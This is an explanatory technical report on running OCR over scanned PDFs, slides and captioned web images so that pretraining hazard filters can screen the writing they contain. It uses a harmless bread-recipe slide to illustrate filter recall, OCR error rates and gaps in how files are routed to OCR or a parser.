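# Optical character recognition as a way to screen text in images, slides and scanned pages for hazardous content

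## Background: training data, captions, scanned pages and hazard filters

Optical character recognition (OCR) is software that turns a picture of text into machine-readable characters. Libraries and offices use it to make scanned paper searchable. AI developers use it to extract training text from page images, because a language model that takes only text as input cannot learn from a photograph of a page. *PubMed-OCR* (2026), which presents a dataset of transcribed biomedical articles, notes that information is effectively invisible to such a model unless it has been faithfully transcribed.

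Most safety filters cannot detect text in images. Some developers remove technical text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons from their training data, using programs that work on characters. A scanned manual, a screenshot or a lecture slide saved as a picture stores its writing as pixels, so these programs cannot read it. The question is how far OCR can enable existing text classifiers to judge such writing.

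### Why developers filter before training

A large AI model acquires most of its general knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of its training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or audio, takes weeks or months, and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of processors. The examples make up the training corpus. A language model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in the corpus. After each error, the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. Developers then refine the resulting base model in post-training, for instance into an assistant that answers questions but refuses some of them.

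A developer who doesn't want a model to explain dangerous procedures can put filters around the finished model, try to remove the knowledge after pretraining, or keep it out of the pretraining data. The argument for keeping it out is that the other two options are weak. Rathi and Radford (2026) argue in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it. Teaching a model to refuse leaves the knowledge in its weights, where clever prompts or a little further training (fine-tuning) can bring it out again. "Unlearning" methods try to remove the knowledge itself, but current ones fail after a few steps of hostile fine-tuning. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) add in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, an Anthropic study, that unlearning can also damage useful abilities.

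The argument is strongest for open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights, and the developers cannot then monitor how people use them or recall the copies. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models on data without texts on dual-use biology. These models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such texts, more than ten times as many as safeguards added after training withstood.

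Filtering did not stop the same models from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge and found that a filtered model with a billion parameters needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical articles to predict such articles as well as an unfiltered model did. Actively suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining, as well as filtering, raised that figure twentyfold. The two studies differ in topic, model size and metric, so their numbers can't be compared directly. Both are consistent with the view that removing documents makes the knowledge harder to acquire but not impossible.

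Several developers filter hazardous material out of their training data. According to OpenAI's *gpt oss* documentation, the company filtered the pretraining data of its open-weight gpt-oss models with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) filters first built for GPT-4o. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes (such as animals, plants and fungi), according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot cut hacking data before it released that model's weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes that developers share their filters for material such as bioweapon protocols, since no developer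 benefits from training on it.

Most of this experience comes from text. The gpt-oss models, for example, trained on text alone. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists extending data curation to other modalities, such as images, as an unsolved problem.

### How writing reaches a corpus

According to Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025), which describes how the company built a training dataset from PDF files, earlier pretraining corpora came almost entirely from the HTML pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. HTML stores text as characters inside tags, so the text is fairly easy to extract and a text filter can process it directly.

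PDFs make up only about 0.6% of that archive, but they tend to be long, dense documents such as reports, government papers and manuals. Hugging Face still had 1.29 billion of them after removing corrupt files and exact duplicates. A PDF is a list of drawing commands, such as "put this letter here" or "paint an image there". A born-digital PDF, one made on a computer, normally stores its text as letters, called the text layer. A parser (a program that reads the file's internal structure) can extract this layer without rendering the page, though columns and tables may come out in the wrong order. A scan of paper usually contains one image per page and no letters, so a parser can't extract any text from it.

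Ordinary image files also contain text. Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, ran a text-recognition program over LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion web images with captions, and found text in 54.6% of them. The images with text included posters, book covers, advertisements, television screenshots and PowerPoint slides. For about 420 million of those images, the caption contained none of the words the program read in the picture.

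The figure of 420 million is too high because it counts misread words as missing. LAION-2B also includes only pairs that an image-matching model called CLIP scored highly, and CLIP tends to give higher scores to images that contain text, so the share of such images on the web at large may well be lower. Most of this text is not a procedure, since only about 2% of the images held more than a hundred separate words. That is still some 40 million images, and the recognition program handled them worst.

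The captions in such collections come largely from alt text, an HTML attribute that describes an image for people who use screen readers. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) notes that the World Wide Web Consortium's guidance on writing alt text has a category for "images of text", but calls the alt text found on the web poorly written and sparse. *Concadia* (2021) estimated that in 2020 about 91% of images on Wikipedia had a visible caption but only 6% had alt text, some of which was just the word "Image".

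Home pages have better alt text. WebAIM (2025), a web-accessibility organisation, examined the home pages of a million popular sites and found no alt text on 18.5% of the images. Of the images with alt text, 13.4% had a file name, a word like "graphic" or a repetition of nearby text. *The WebAIM Million Report 2026* (Lancaster and Cutmore, 2026) still found missing, repetitive or questionable alt text on more than one in four images.

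Even a well-written caption is a poor guide to what else an image contains. *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023) compared two filters on LAION data, one that scored alt text for hate speech and one that checked only the image for unsafe content. Their results correlated only slightly, and each filter missed items that the other flagged. The study did not cover weapons, and its image filter did not read words, but the results give a reason to doubt that an image is safe just because its caption is.

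### The bread slide

A harmless example makes the differences concrete. A baking teacher prepares a lecture, and its twelfth slide reads:

1. Mix 500 g flour, 7 g yeast and 10 g salt
2. Add 320 ml water
3. Knead for 10 minutes
4. Let the dough rise for 1 hour
5. Bake for 35 minutes at 220 °C

A teacher saves a slide as a picture and puts it on a web page. When the page software prompts for alt text, the teacher types "slide 12".

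Suppose now that a developer wants a model with no knowledge of bread. A caption-based filter judges an image only by its caption or alt text. Here that text is two words unrelated to baking, so the filter lets the image through. A PDF parser can't read the image because it is not a PDF. An OCR program works on the pixels and returns the five steps, perhaps with a letter or a number wrong. The text that OCR or a parser produces from a page or an image is called a transcript.

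The outcome changes with the way the teacher stores the recipe:

| Form of the recipe | Input to a caption-based filter | Output of a PDF parser | Output of an OCR program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed into a web page | None, as there is no image | None, as there is no PDF | Not needed |
| Slides exported to PDF, with a text layer | Usually none | The five steps, possibly out of order | The five steps, possibly with misreadings |
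| Printed slide, scanned to PDF | Usually none | Nothing | The five steps, with more risk of misreadings |
| Slide saved as an image | "slide 12" | None, as there is no PDF | The five steps |
| Screenshot posted with a short caption | "for Sunday!" | None, as there is no PDF | The five steps, plus the clock and menus on the screen |

In the first two rows a text filter can do its work without OCR. In the other three, the recipe exists only as pixels.

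The effect of a miss depends on the model. If the developer is training a text-only model, the picture is left out of the training data unless someone transcribes it to gain more text, and the transcript then goes through the text filter like any other document. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and writes text. Its developer may train it on the picture itself, in which case all five steps enter the training data under the label "slide 12".

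### Scores, thresholds and errors

A hazard classifier scores text for dangerous technical knowledge. Chen and colleagues describe the usual method, in which the classifier scores every document in the corpus for harmfulness and the developer removes those that score above a chosen threshold, which was 0.939 in one of their experiments. To illustrate with invented scores, a classifier for bread instead of weapons might give the transcript of the slide 0.97 and a page on the history of wheat 0.70. A threshold of 0.939 would remove only the slide, and a threshold of 0.60 would remove both. The words "slide 12" on their own might score 0.01, which is too low for any sensible threshold to catch.

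Scoring every document with a neural network costs money, so some developers first search documents for terms on a blocklist. Matches flag a document or send it for a closer check. O'Brien and colleagues sent a document to their classifier only if it contained at least two listed terms, so a simple word search cleared more than nine in ten documents. A blocklist for bread might include "yeast", "knead" and "dough". All three words appear in the transcript, but none appear in the alt text.

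A filter's recall is the share of hazardous items that it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged items that are hazardous. For example, a filter for bread recipes might screen a corpus of 1,000 documents, 20 of which are bread recipes. At a high threshold, it flags 18 documents, 15 of them recipes, so its recall is 15/20, or 75%, and its precision is 15/18, or 83%. At a lower threshold, it flags 38 documents, 19 of them recipes. Recall rises to 95%, but precision falls to 50% because the filter also flags 19 harmless documents on pizza, brewing and the biology of yeast.

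Developers who worry more about missing hazardous content than about losing harmless data choose a lower filtering threshold. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately filtered too much for this reason, and Rathi and Radford found that giving up precision for recall can make even a mediocre classifier useful.

The transcript needs a measure of its own. The most common is the character error rate (CER), which compares the transcript with the true text:

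CER = (substituted + deleted + inserted characters) / (characters in the true text)

The third step on the slide, "Knead for 10 minutes", has 20 characters including spaces. If OCR returns "Kneadfor 1O minutess", it has dropped a space, replaced the zero with the letter O and added an s. That is three errors in 20 characters, a CER of 15%. The rate can exceed 100% because some OCR models hallucinate fluent text that is not on the page. If a model reads all 20 characters correctly but then adds 30 invented ones, the CER is 150%.

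CER counts every wrong character equally, even if one error changes the meaning more than another. If OCR reads "Knead for 10 minutes" as "Kneed for 10 minutes" or "Knead for 90 minutes", the CER is 5% in both cases. A baker would still understand the first version, but the second gives the wrong kneading time. A classifier that looks for baking vocabulary might be affected only by the first, because "Kneed" replaces a word on its list. A low CER therefore does not by itself show that a classifier will label the text correctly.

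Recall depends on which documents are counted. If a corpus holds 100 bread recipes, 60 as text and 40 only as images, a text classifier that catches every recipe it receives has a recall of 100% on the text and 60% on the whole corpus. OCR can recover some of the missing 40 if someone runs it on the right images and the transcripts keep the words the classifier responds to.

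## What a model learns from text it sees only as pixels

The harm an OCR error does depends on how the developer uses the transcript. In a text-only corpus, the transcript is the training data, so the model can't learn from that file any word that OCR missed. A multimodal corpus also includes the picture itself, and the developer may use the transcript only to run the hazard classifier. A word that OCR misses can then get past the classifier and still reach the model in the picture.

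Take the bread slide again. OCR might garble it, return nothing, or hallucinate a paragraph.

| OCR output for the slide | Text-only corpus | Multimodal corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Garbled recipe ("Knced f0r 1O rninutes") | If the classifier misses it, the model trains on the garbled recipe | If the classifier misses it, the model trains on the clear picture |
| Nothing | The model learns nothing from the slide | The classifier has no words to score, so the picture usually stays in |
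| An invented paragraph about gardening | The model trains on the gardening text and never on the recipe | The classifier passes the gardening text, and the model trains on the picture of the recipe |

In the text-only corpus, the errors partly cancel out, because damage that hides the recipe from the classifier also hides it from the model. But a blocklist catches "knead" only if it is spelled correctly, while a language model trained on billions of ordinary sentences can probably still recognize it in "Knced". A lightly garbled page is therefore a bigger concern in that corpus than an unreadable one.

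In a multimodal corpus, the classifier screens the damaged OCR transcript but the model trains on the original image, so errors that hide hazardous text from the classifier do not remove it from the training data. A developer could drop every picture that seems to contain writing but yields no usable transcript. That would remove many harmless pictures, and it would miss those for which the OCR system hallucinated a plausible transcript.

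Many developers of multimodal models also train the model to produce the transcript when given the page. A hallucinated transcript then both misleads the filter and teaches the model to invent text. *LightOnOCR* (2026) describes guarding against this by adding blank pages to the training set, so that the model learns a consistent output for an empty page.

A model trained on a picture may not learn everything written in it. What it learns depends on the training objective, the score that training pushes the model to improve.

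### Matching images to captions

CLIP, the image-matching model that selected the LAION pairs, consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, f(image), and the other turns a caption into a list of the same length, g(caption). The similarity between them is

similarity = f(image) · g(caption) / (‖f(image)‖ ‖g(caption)‖)

Training takes a batch of image-caption pairs, raises the similarity of each image to its own caption and lowers its similarity to the other captions in the batch. This rewards the model for using anything in the pixels that helps pick out the right caption. Reading the words printed in an image is an easy way to find the match when the caption repeats them, but the five baking steps on the slide barely help if the caption is "slide 12".

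Captions often repeat words printed in the image. Lin and colleagues compared the LAION-2B captions with the words their program read in the images. About 15% of caption words exactly matched a word in the image. Counting near matches, to allow for misread letters, raised the figure to about 30%. Among images that contained writing, the figures were 28% for exact matches and 56% with near matches included.

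In a much smaller study, *T-MARS*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023) sorted 500 LAION pairs by hand. In 20.7% of them, printed text was the only thing in the image that matched the caption, as on many book covers. In another 19.1%, both the text and the picture matched it, so about 40% had text related to the caption. A further 9.8% had unrelated text, such as the name of a website, bringing the share of images with writing on them to about half.

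With a sample of 500, the hand count has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. It agrees fairly well with the 54.6% that Lin and colleagues got from software, which suggests that their program was not falsely detecting text on a large scale. However, both studies used LAION, so CLIP's bias toward images with writing affects both results.

CLIP strongly favours images whose writing matches the caption. When Lin and colleagues painted over the writing in images, the average similarity CLIP gave between image and caption fell from 0.336 to 0.297. Painting over randomly placed patches of similar shape lowered it only to 0.326. They also trained new CLIP models on pairs whose captions repeated the printed text. These models became good at spotting text but lost most of their general ability to recognise pictures. *Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models*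 (2025) found that vision language models learn to match a picture of a sentence with the sentence itself rather suddenly, after a certain point in training.

CLIP does not write text, so a user cannot get a recipe from it. But its image network often becomes the front end of a vision-language model, where it mainly contributes an ability to read text in images. The network can also retain some details that captions omit. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) describes experiments in which CLIP models had memorised objects missing from the captions of their training images. Showing the same for printed sentences would take a separate experiment.

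### What the overlap means for caption-based filters

Captions share some words with their images, so a caption-based filter can detect some of the writing in an image. The 30% figure doesn't show how much, because it is the share of *caption* words that appear in the image. The filter's success depends on the share of the image's words that appear in the caption.

Suppose the baking teacher had typed "Knead, rise and bake bread" instead of "slide 12". Four of the caption's five words are on the slide, an overlap of 80%. But the slide has 33 words, not counting the step numbers, so the caption contains only 12% of them and none of the quantities, times or temperatures. A classifier would probably recognise the subject from this caption. A blocklist of "yeast", "knead" and "dough" that requires two matches would match only "knead" and let the slide through.

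Lin and colleagues also found that captions were more likely to repeat large print than small print. This helps with screening book covers and posters, whose titles tend to state the subject, but less with a manual page or a dense slide, where the procedure is in the small print.

Some image filters, including T-MARS, remove text-heavy pictures for reasons unrelated to safety. T-MARS masks the text in each image, recomputes the image's similarity to its caption, and discards the half of the collection with the lowest scores. According to Maini and colleagues, an image containing only text was as bad for learning visual features as a mislabelled one. T-MARS would probably discard a slide of plain text. Developers of vision-language models, by contrast, seek out pages of text because they want their models to read documents.

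### Predicting captions and transcripts

A vision-language model usually trains on an image followed by a target text. The training algorithm scores the model on each token of that text:

loss = −Σ log p(next target token | image, earlier target tokens)

In this formula, the image is only an input for predicting the target. If a slide shows a recipe and its target is "slide 12", the formula does not reward the model for storing the recipe, though the model may still retain traces of it.

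The target is sometimes longer. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the developers of Qwen3-VL, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, replaced sparse captions such as generic alt text with fuller descriptions written by a language model. A new caption for the slide might well quote the five steps. The recipe would then enter training as ordinary text, and a text classifier could catch it there without OCR.

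In transcription tasks, a model is trained to output the writing in an image, and recent technical reports show that such tasks have become common. The Qwen developers used 30 million images with text collected in-house, about 30 million synthetic multilingual samples, 3 million PDFs from Common Crawl and 4 million internal documents. For long documents, they placed several page images first and the corresponding text after them. The training mix for *DeepSeek-OCR* (2025), a specialised reading model, was 70% OCR data, 20% general images and 10% plain text. *Training Long-Context Vision-Language Models Effectively with Generalization Beyond 128K Context* (2026) drew on a pool of more than 1.5 million PDFs, including books and technical manuals. The researchers turned each page into an image and used an OCR model's output as the transcription target.

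The transcript already exists, so to screen the text the developer only has to run the classifier on it. It is unclear whether developers do this for weapons-related text. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* mentions a model that screened web documents for "harmful or low-value categories", but its examples are advertisements, promotional content and clickbait.

Transcribing a page may teach a model few of the facts on it if the print is legible, because the model can produce the right answer by copying. Memorising the facts becomes useful when the print is hard to read and copying fails.

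*Extracting Training Data from Document-Based VQA Models* (Pinto, Rauschmayr and colleagues, 2024) supports this reasoning with an experiment on privacy. The researchers trained three models to answer questions about scanned business documents, then blanked out the answer on a page from the training set and repeated the question. To separate memory from good guessing, they compared each model with a twin that had never trained on the test items. Out of 4,654 items, a model called Donut answered 63 that its twin could not with sharp training images, and 756 (16%) with the blurriest. Some of the recovered answers had appeared only once in the training set. A larger model, PaLI-3, memorised much less when trained on sharp images.

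The model saw the answers as pixels and was also trained to produce them as text. The experiment shows that a single page can be enough for a model to remember words under those conditions, but it does not show that a model remembers words it has seen only as pixels.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MiniCPM-V 4.5*, used the same effect deliberately so that their model could learn from papers and textbooks without relying on PDF parsers, which fail on complicated layouts. They damaged parts of each page image and trained the model to restore the original text. With light noise, it could still read the words. With heavy noise, it had to combine blurred letters with context. Where they masked the text completely, it had to infer the words from the rest of the page and from what it had already learned, much as a language model does when it predicts the next word.

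In a small comparison, this method beat training on the output of an external parser by 51.4 to 49.0 on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, and by 617 to 576 on OCRBench, a reading test. MMMU is too broad to show where the model learned any particular fact, but the masked-text task clearly rewards the model for storing facts from documents. A hazard filter for such training should therefore run on the page's original text, because that is the text the model is trained to predict.

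### Predicting the image itself

Some newer models learn to predict images, either as discrete image tokens or as numerical features of small patches. Any printed words in an image are then part of what the model learns to predict, and training doesn't require a transcript. A developer who wants to screen these images with a text classifier therefore has to run OCR just for that purpose.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence*, compared training on extracted text with training on page images. They continued training four existing models on one collection of scientific PDFs, making two versions of each. One version received about 80 billion tokens of text extracted by a parser. The other received page images, about 20 billion visual tokens, and learned to identify the features of the next image patch from among many candidates. Both versions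 also trained on the same ordinary text.

The page-image version scored higher than the parsed-text version in all sixteen comparisons across four text-only tests of science, mathematics and general knowledge, though some margins were under half a point. On graduate-level science questions, Llama 3.1's score rose from 39.7 to 43.9 with parsed text and to 47.1 with page images. Most of the advantage came from material rich in figures, equations and tables, and the two versions performed about equally on text-heavy material.

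So training on page images without a transcript can make a model better at answering written science questions. It is less clear whether the model learned particular facts from the pages, because the tests measured reasoning and broad knowledge, and the starting models had already trained on huge text collections that may have included some of the same papers.

Li, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?*, tested particular facts, and their results point the other way. They invented 350 facts about a fictional world and showed each only in images, about 25 per fact. Fifty concerned the title printed on a book, and another fifty the number on a player's jersey. The written prompt named the book or the player but left out the title or the number. Three models that can both draw and write trained on these images, and the researchers then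 asked for the facts in two ways:

| Model | Titles drawn correctly | Titles given in words | Numbers drawn correctly | Numbers given in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 36% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| GLM-Omni | 16% | 0% | 72% | 2% |
| SenseNova-U1 | 78% | 0% | 88% | 0% |

A drawn title could have up to three wrong characters and still count as correct, while a written title had to match exactly. This difference can't explain the result for numbers, which had to be exact in both. Training the models to answer written questions about half of the books and players did not help with the other half, where the score for titles and numbers stayed at zero.

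The researchers trained the models further on a mix of drawing and answering, then let them draw a picture before answering. Accuracy on the numbers rose to 4%, 36% and 20%. The information was already in the weights, but a written question alone did not retrieve it.

Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) had earlier named this gap *Modal Aphasia*. They found that ChatGPT-5 made errors on about 6% of the checked details when it redrew famous film posters, but on 45% when it described the same posters in words. They warn that filtering only one kind of data can leave a harmful concept available in another. Testing a filtered model only with written questions could miss harmful concepts it can still draw.

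### Do the facts come from plain text anyway?

Text in images would matter little if a model learned most facts from plain text and the images only repeated them. There is decent evidence for the first condition. Many vision-language models begin as finished language models, to which developers attach an image network. *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (2025) notes that the factual knowledge in such systems comes from the language model's earlier training on text, and finds that they have trouble recalling it when a picture replaces a name.

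A Meta study, *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), trained models from scratch with different mixtures of data. Adding text, up to 200 billion tokens, to a fixed amount of image data steadily improved the models' answers to questions about images, including questions that required knowledge. Adding captioned images to a fixed amount of text slightly lowered scores on language tests, and adding image-generation data made little difference to them. But the images were 350 million captioned stock pictures, which are a poor source of written knowledge, so the results are weak evidence about what models would learn from scanned textbooks.

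A model can sometimes apply what it learns from images to text. Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, created 100 fictional people and trained a model to name each one from pictures. The model could then often name the same people from written descriptions, though less reliably than from new pictures. Larger models scored higher on both tasks, but the proportion that carried over from pictures to descriptions hardly changed.

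This result looks more hopeful for transfer than that of Li and colleagues, but the set-ups differ. The people's names were text targets throughout, and only the clue changed from a picture to a description. The printed book titles never appeared as text, which is closer to a recipe that exists only on a slide.

There is little evidence that text in images merely repeats what the corpus already holds as plain text. No study seems to have measured how much of a vision-language model's knowledge comes from text that appears in its training data only as images. Text about common subjects such as bread surely has many plain-text copies, but an old technical manual may exist only as a scan.

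The argument that images can be ignored because they duplicate plain text gets weaker as the text filter improves. An effective filter removes the plain-text copies, so the images that get past it may become the model's only source of the hazardous content.

Researchers could settle much of this by printing invented procedures on page images, mixing the images into the pretraining of an ordinary vision-language model without transcribing them, and later asking the model for the steps in writing. No published study appears to have done this. Li and colleagues came closest, but they used short facts, a few thousand training steps and models that generate images. The near-zero scores on written answers are somewhat reassuring, but the experiment is too narrow to justify treating a hazardous page as harmless once OCR has missed it.

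## Which files and images are sent to OCR

OCR can help a hazard classifier only with the files it is run on. Developers who build large corpora rarely run it on everything, because it costs far more than extracting a text layer. They usually sort the files first, then send some to OCR and the rest to a cheap parser. If a page that needs OCR goes to the parser by mistake, its words go unread, however accurate the OCR software is.

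The main example is FinePDFs, Hugging Face's dataset of PDF text. Hugging Face used OCR to get training text, not to look for weapons knowledge. The dataset card describes only one content filter, which removed spam and advertisements from the English files. A developer using a hazard classifier would also have to decide which files to send to OCR.

Hugging Face released the dataset on 7 September 2025. Its longer account of the work is dated 6 January 2025, but the year must be a mistake for 2026, because the account cites a paper from December 2025. *HuggingFace echoes SafeDocs* (2026), a news post from the PDF Association, an industry body, dates the account 6 January 2026.

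### Collecting the files

Common Crawl holds relatively few PDFs, and many of its copies are incomplete. The archive keeps only the first 5 MB of a file, up from 1 MB before spring 2025. According to Hugging Face, the 1 MB limit and other download problems cut off about 2% of HTML pages but 25.6% of PDFs in one crawl from early 2023. A PDF's index is normally at the end of the file, so a program may be unable to open a truncated copy.

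The truncated files are also longer than average. *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text* (2026) examined a corpus of web PDFs in which Common Crawl had truncated 23% of the documents, which held 63% of the text. Under the newer limit, it would still truncate 6% of the documents, which hold 30% of the text. A developer who takes PDFs straight from the archive therefore gets plenty of leaflets and forms but loses many manuals and books.

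Hugging Face went back to the original websites for the missing files. It downloaded 162 million files from a list of 303 million addresses, and 137 million of those files were PDFs. The success rate fell steeply for older crawls because many of the links were dead. A file that is no longer on the web can't enter a new corpus, but a developer who crawled it years ago may still have a copy to screen.

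The refetched files made up 131 million of the 1.29 billion PDFs left after clean-up.

### Choosing between OCR and a parser

Early tests suggested that an end-to-end OCR model, a single neural network that turns a page image into text, would give the best transcripts. But running one on all 1.29 billion files would have far exceeded Hugging Face's budget for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run such models. The company decided to use OCR only on files where a parser would fail, so it needed a quick way to identify them.

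Hugging Face staff labelled 1,620 PDFs by hand. (The dataset card gives the number as 1,350, but the released label set has about 1,620 rows.) Of the 1,388 files that Common Crawl had stored whole, 144 (10%) needed OCR, compared with 83 (36%) of the 232 it had cut off. The higher share is expected, because the cut-off files are large and scans are bulky. Hugging Face sent all the cut-off files it refetched to OCR without further sorting.

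For the rest it trained a classifier with XGBoost, a method that adds up the results of many small decision trees. The classifier used 7 measurements of the whole file and 120 page measurements, taken from eight randomly chosen pages. To test it, Hugging Face set aside a fifth of the labelled files and calculated the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

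The classifier, which flags files that need OCR, scored 0.71, slightly better than the 0.67 of a detector from MinerU, an existing PDF tool. If its precision and recall were equal, both would be 71%, and nearly three in ten files that needed OCR would have gone to the parser instead. The score is also imprecise. A test set of a fifth of the labelled files would contain only about 45 that needed OCR, so a different sample could easily have moved the score by ten points.

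F1 describes the classifier at one threshold, and Hugging Face then adjusted the threshold to favour recall as far as its GPU budget allowed. It published no recall figure for the final setting, but its file counts give some idea of how generous that setting was:

| Route | Files sent | Files processed successfully | Files that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCR | 368.8 million | 318.2 million (86%) | 50.6 million |
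| Cheap parser | 918.5 million | 909.8 million (99%) | 8.8 million |

The 131 million refetched files went to OCR automatically. The classifier picked out about 238 million others, which is 21% of the files it judged and about twice the 10% that needed OCR in the hand-labelled sample. If the sample resembles the whole collection, about 120 million of the files the classifier judged needed OCR. It would have left 12 million of those with the parser at 90% recall, or 35 million at 71%.

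The OCR failures are the larger known loss, leaving 50.6 million files with no transcript to classify. A developer who trains on page images would have to drop these files or train on them unscreened. Some files counted as processed may also be missing pages, because Hugging Face discarded pages on which the OCR model ran out of space, repeated itself or failed altogether.

### Stricter sorting rules

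Hugging Face took the idea of sorting from *CCpdf* (Turski, Stanisławek and colleagues, 2023), which built an earlier and much smaller corpus from 1.1 million PDFs with 14.5 million pages. A file went to the parser only if it had more than 100 characters of visible text, no hidden text and no images. Hidden text usually indicates a scan, because scanning software often stores its OCR output invisibly behind the picture of the page.

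The researchers checked the rule against 967 hand-labelled files, and it sent 219 of them to the parser. Fifteen of those should have gone to OCR, and a logo with writing in the page background caused all 15 errors. The rule correctly sent 97% of the 496 files that needed OCR, but it also sent 267 files that a parser could have handled, so 77% of the sample went to OCR. For hazard screening this is the safer mistake, since an unnecessary OCR run wastes computing time but leaves no page unread.

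In the hand-labeled samples, 51% of CCpdf files needed OCR, against 14% of Hugging Face's. Scans made up 18% of the CCpdf sample, which is close to Hugging Face's figure. Most of the gap comes from another 33% that were born-digital but still marked as needing OCR, apparently because their pages had pictures containing text. Hugging Face wanted to know whether a parser could extract a document's main text, while Turski and colleagues wanted all the text, which is also what a hazard classifier needs.

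Neither percentage holds for the web as a whole. Turski and colleagues took at most three files per website for each of eleven languages, fewer for English and German, and warn against generalising from the result.

A developer with a smaller collection can skip the sorting. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a crawl of 238 million PDFs, mainly from academic sites. The developers removed spam and files not in English, then ran an OCR model on every remaining file, whether or not it had a text layer. They used the text layer for pages where OCR failed, and excluded any file in which more than one page in 250 needed this fallback. This left 160 million documents.

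The exclusion rule was meant to maintain text quality, but it would also suit a safety filter because it keeps out of the corpus files that are mostly legible but contain many unread pages. However, the collection was less than a fifth the size of Hugging Face's.

### What the parser leaves unread

Hugging Face sent 918.5 million files to a parser instead of OCR. The parser can't properly extract the text in these files that appears in scans wrongly judged not to need OCR, on scanned pages in files that also have digital pages, or inside pictures.

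When a scan is mistaken for a file that doesn't need OCR, the parser extracts either nothing or an old hidden text layer, including any errors the scanning software made. An empty result is easy to notice, so a developer could send any file that yields almost no words per page to OCR. An old text layer is harder to spot because it looks like ordinary extracted text.

PDFs that mix pages with a proper text layer and pages that are only scans are harder to sort. In *OCR or not classifier*, a discussion on the dataset's web page, a user called MaartenMarx described such files, which arose when an office blacked out passages and then scanned those pages again. He asked whether Hugging Face had tried sorting page by page. One of the developers replied that sorting whole documents made the logic much simpler and helped to keep the GPUs busy.

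With whole-document sorting, a few scanned pages can easily go unnoticed. Suppose a 200-page manual for a bakery has 190 digital pages and a 10-page scanned appendix of recipes. The chance that eight random pages include none of the recipes is

(190/200) × (189/199) × … × (183/193) ≈ 66%

The classifier would then receive eight digital pages and most likely send the manual to the parser, which would skip the recipes. Even if the sample included one scanned page, the classifier might still label the manual as digital.

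A sample of eight pages can cover the whole of most PDFs. Dual Lab's *PDF trends 2026Q2* (2026) counted pages in the 20.6 million PDFs of Common Crawl's June 2026 crawl and found that about two thirds had seven pages or fewer. The sample can miss hazardous text in the longer third, which includes the manuals and books.

Both kinds of sorting miss pictures inside digital pages. If someone pastes the bread slide into a typed course handbook, every page of the handbook has a text layer. A page-by-page classifier would probably label them all digital, and the parser would extract only the typed paragraphs around the slide. A hazard classifier for bread might then receive only a chapter on the history of wheat. Hugging Face lists among the dataset's limitations that its parser can't extract text within images.

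This could affect many files. In the CCpdf sample, 41% of the born-digital files needed OCR, and the same proportion of the files that Hugging Face processed without OCR would be about 370 million. This estimate is loose because the two samples differ and much of the missing text is probably logos and chart labels. Nobody seems to have counted how many of the pictures contain instructions.

Some text inside figures is stored as characters that the parser can extract. Chart labels often came out as stray numbers and letters, so Hugging Face also removed figure text unless more than 80% of its characters were letters. This rule would remove "Add 320 ml water" if it were the only text in a figure, because 10 of its 16 characters, or 63%, are letters. A rule that improves training text can therefore remove quantities that a hazard classifier might have used.

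These gaps matter mainly when a developer trains a model on page images of the same PDFs but screens only the extracted text. The classifier would pass the baking handbook based on its typed paragraphs, and the model would train on the page with the slide. To prevent this, the developer would have to run OCR on whole page images, as the *Olmo 3* developers did, or at least on every picture large enough to hold a paragraph.

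### Slides, image files and scanned books

Common Crawl mostly collects files that its crawler treats as text. Turski and colleagues note that these include HTML and PDF but not image files, Word documents or Excel sheets. A slide saved as an image therefore usually reaches a corpus through a collection such as LAION, whose makers followed image links on web pages. There is no parser that can quickly extract its text, so the developer either runs OCR or relies on the caption. Running OCR on a whole collection is possible, as Lin and colleagues showed with LAION-2B.

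Common Crawl includes slide decks exported to PDF. There seems to be no published count of them, but page shapes in the CCpdf corpus give a rough upper limit. About a quarter of the pages had non-standard proportions, and another 9% or so were standard paper in landscape orientation. Slides are nearly always wider than they are tall, so they can make up at most about a third of that sample. The true share is probably much lower, because these pages also include posters, leaflets and wide tables.

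Books come from libraries and, more recently, from AI companies' own scanning projects. Harvard's Institutional Books corpus, which Hugging Face mentions as a smaller alternative to web data, consists of scanned library volumes. *Order on Fair Use* (2025), a ruling by the US District Court for the Northern District of California in the copyright case *Bartz v. Anthropic*, describes a commercial project. Anthropic spent many millions of dollars on millions of print books, many of them second-hand. Its contractors cut off the bindings, trimmed and scanned the pages, and threw the paper away. Each book became a PDF with page images and machine-readable text.

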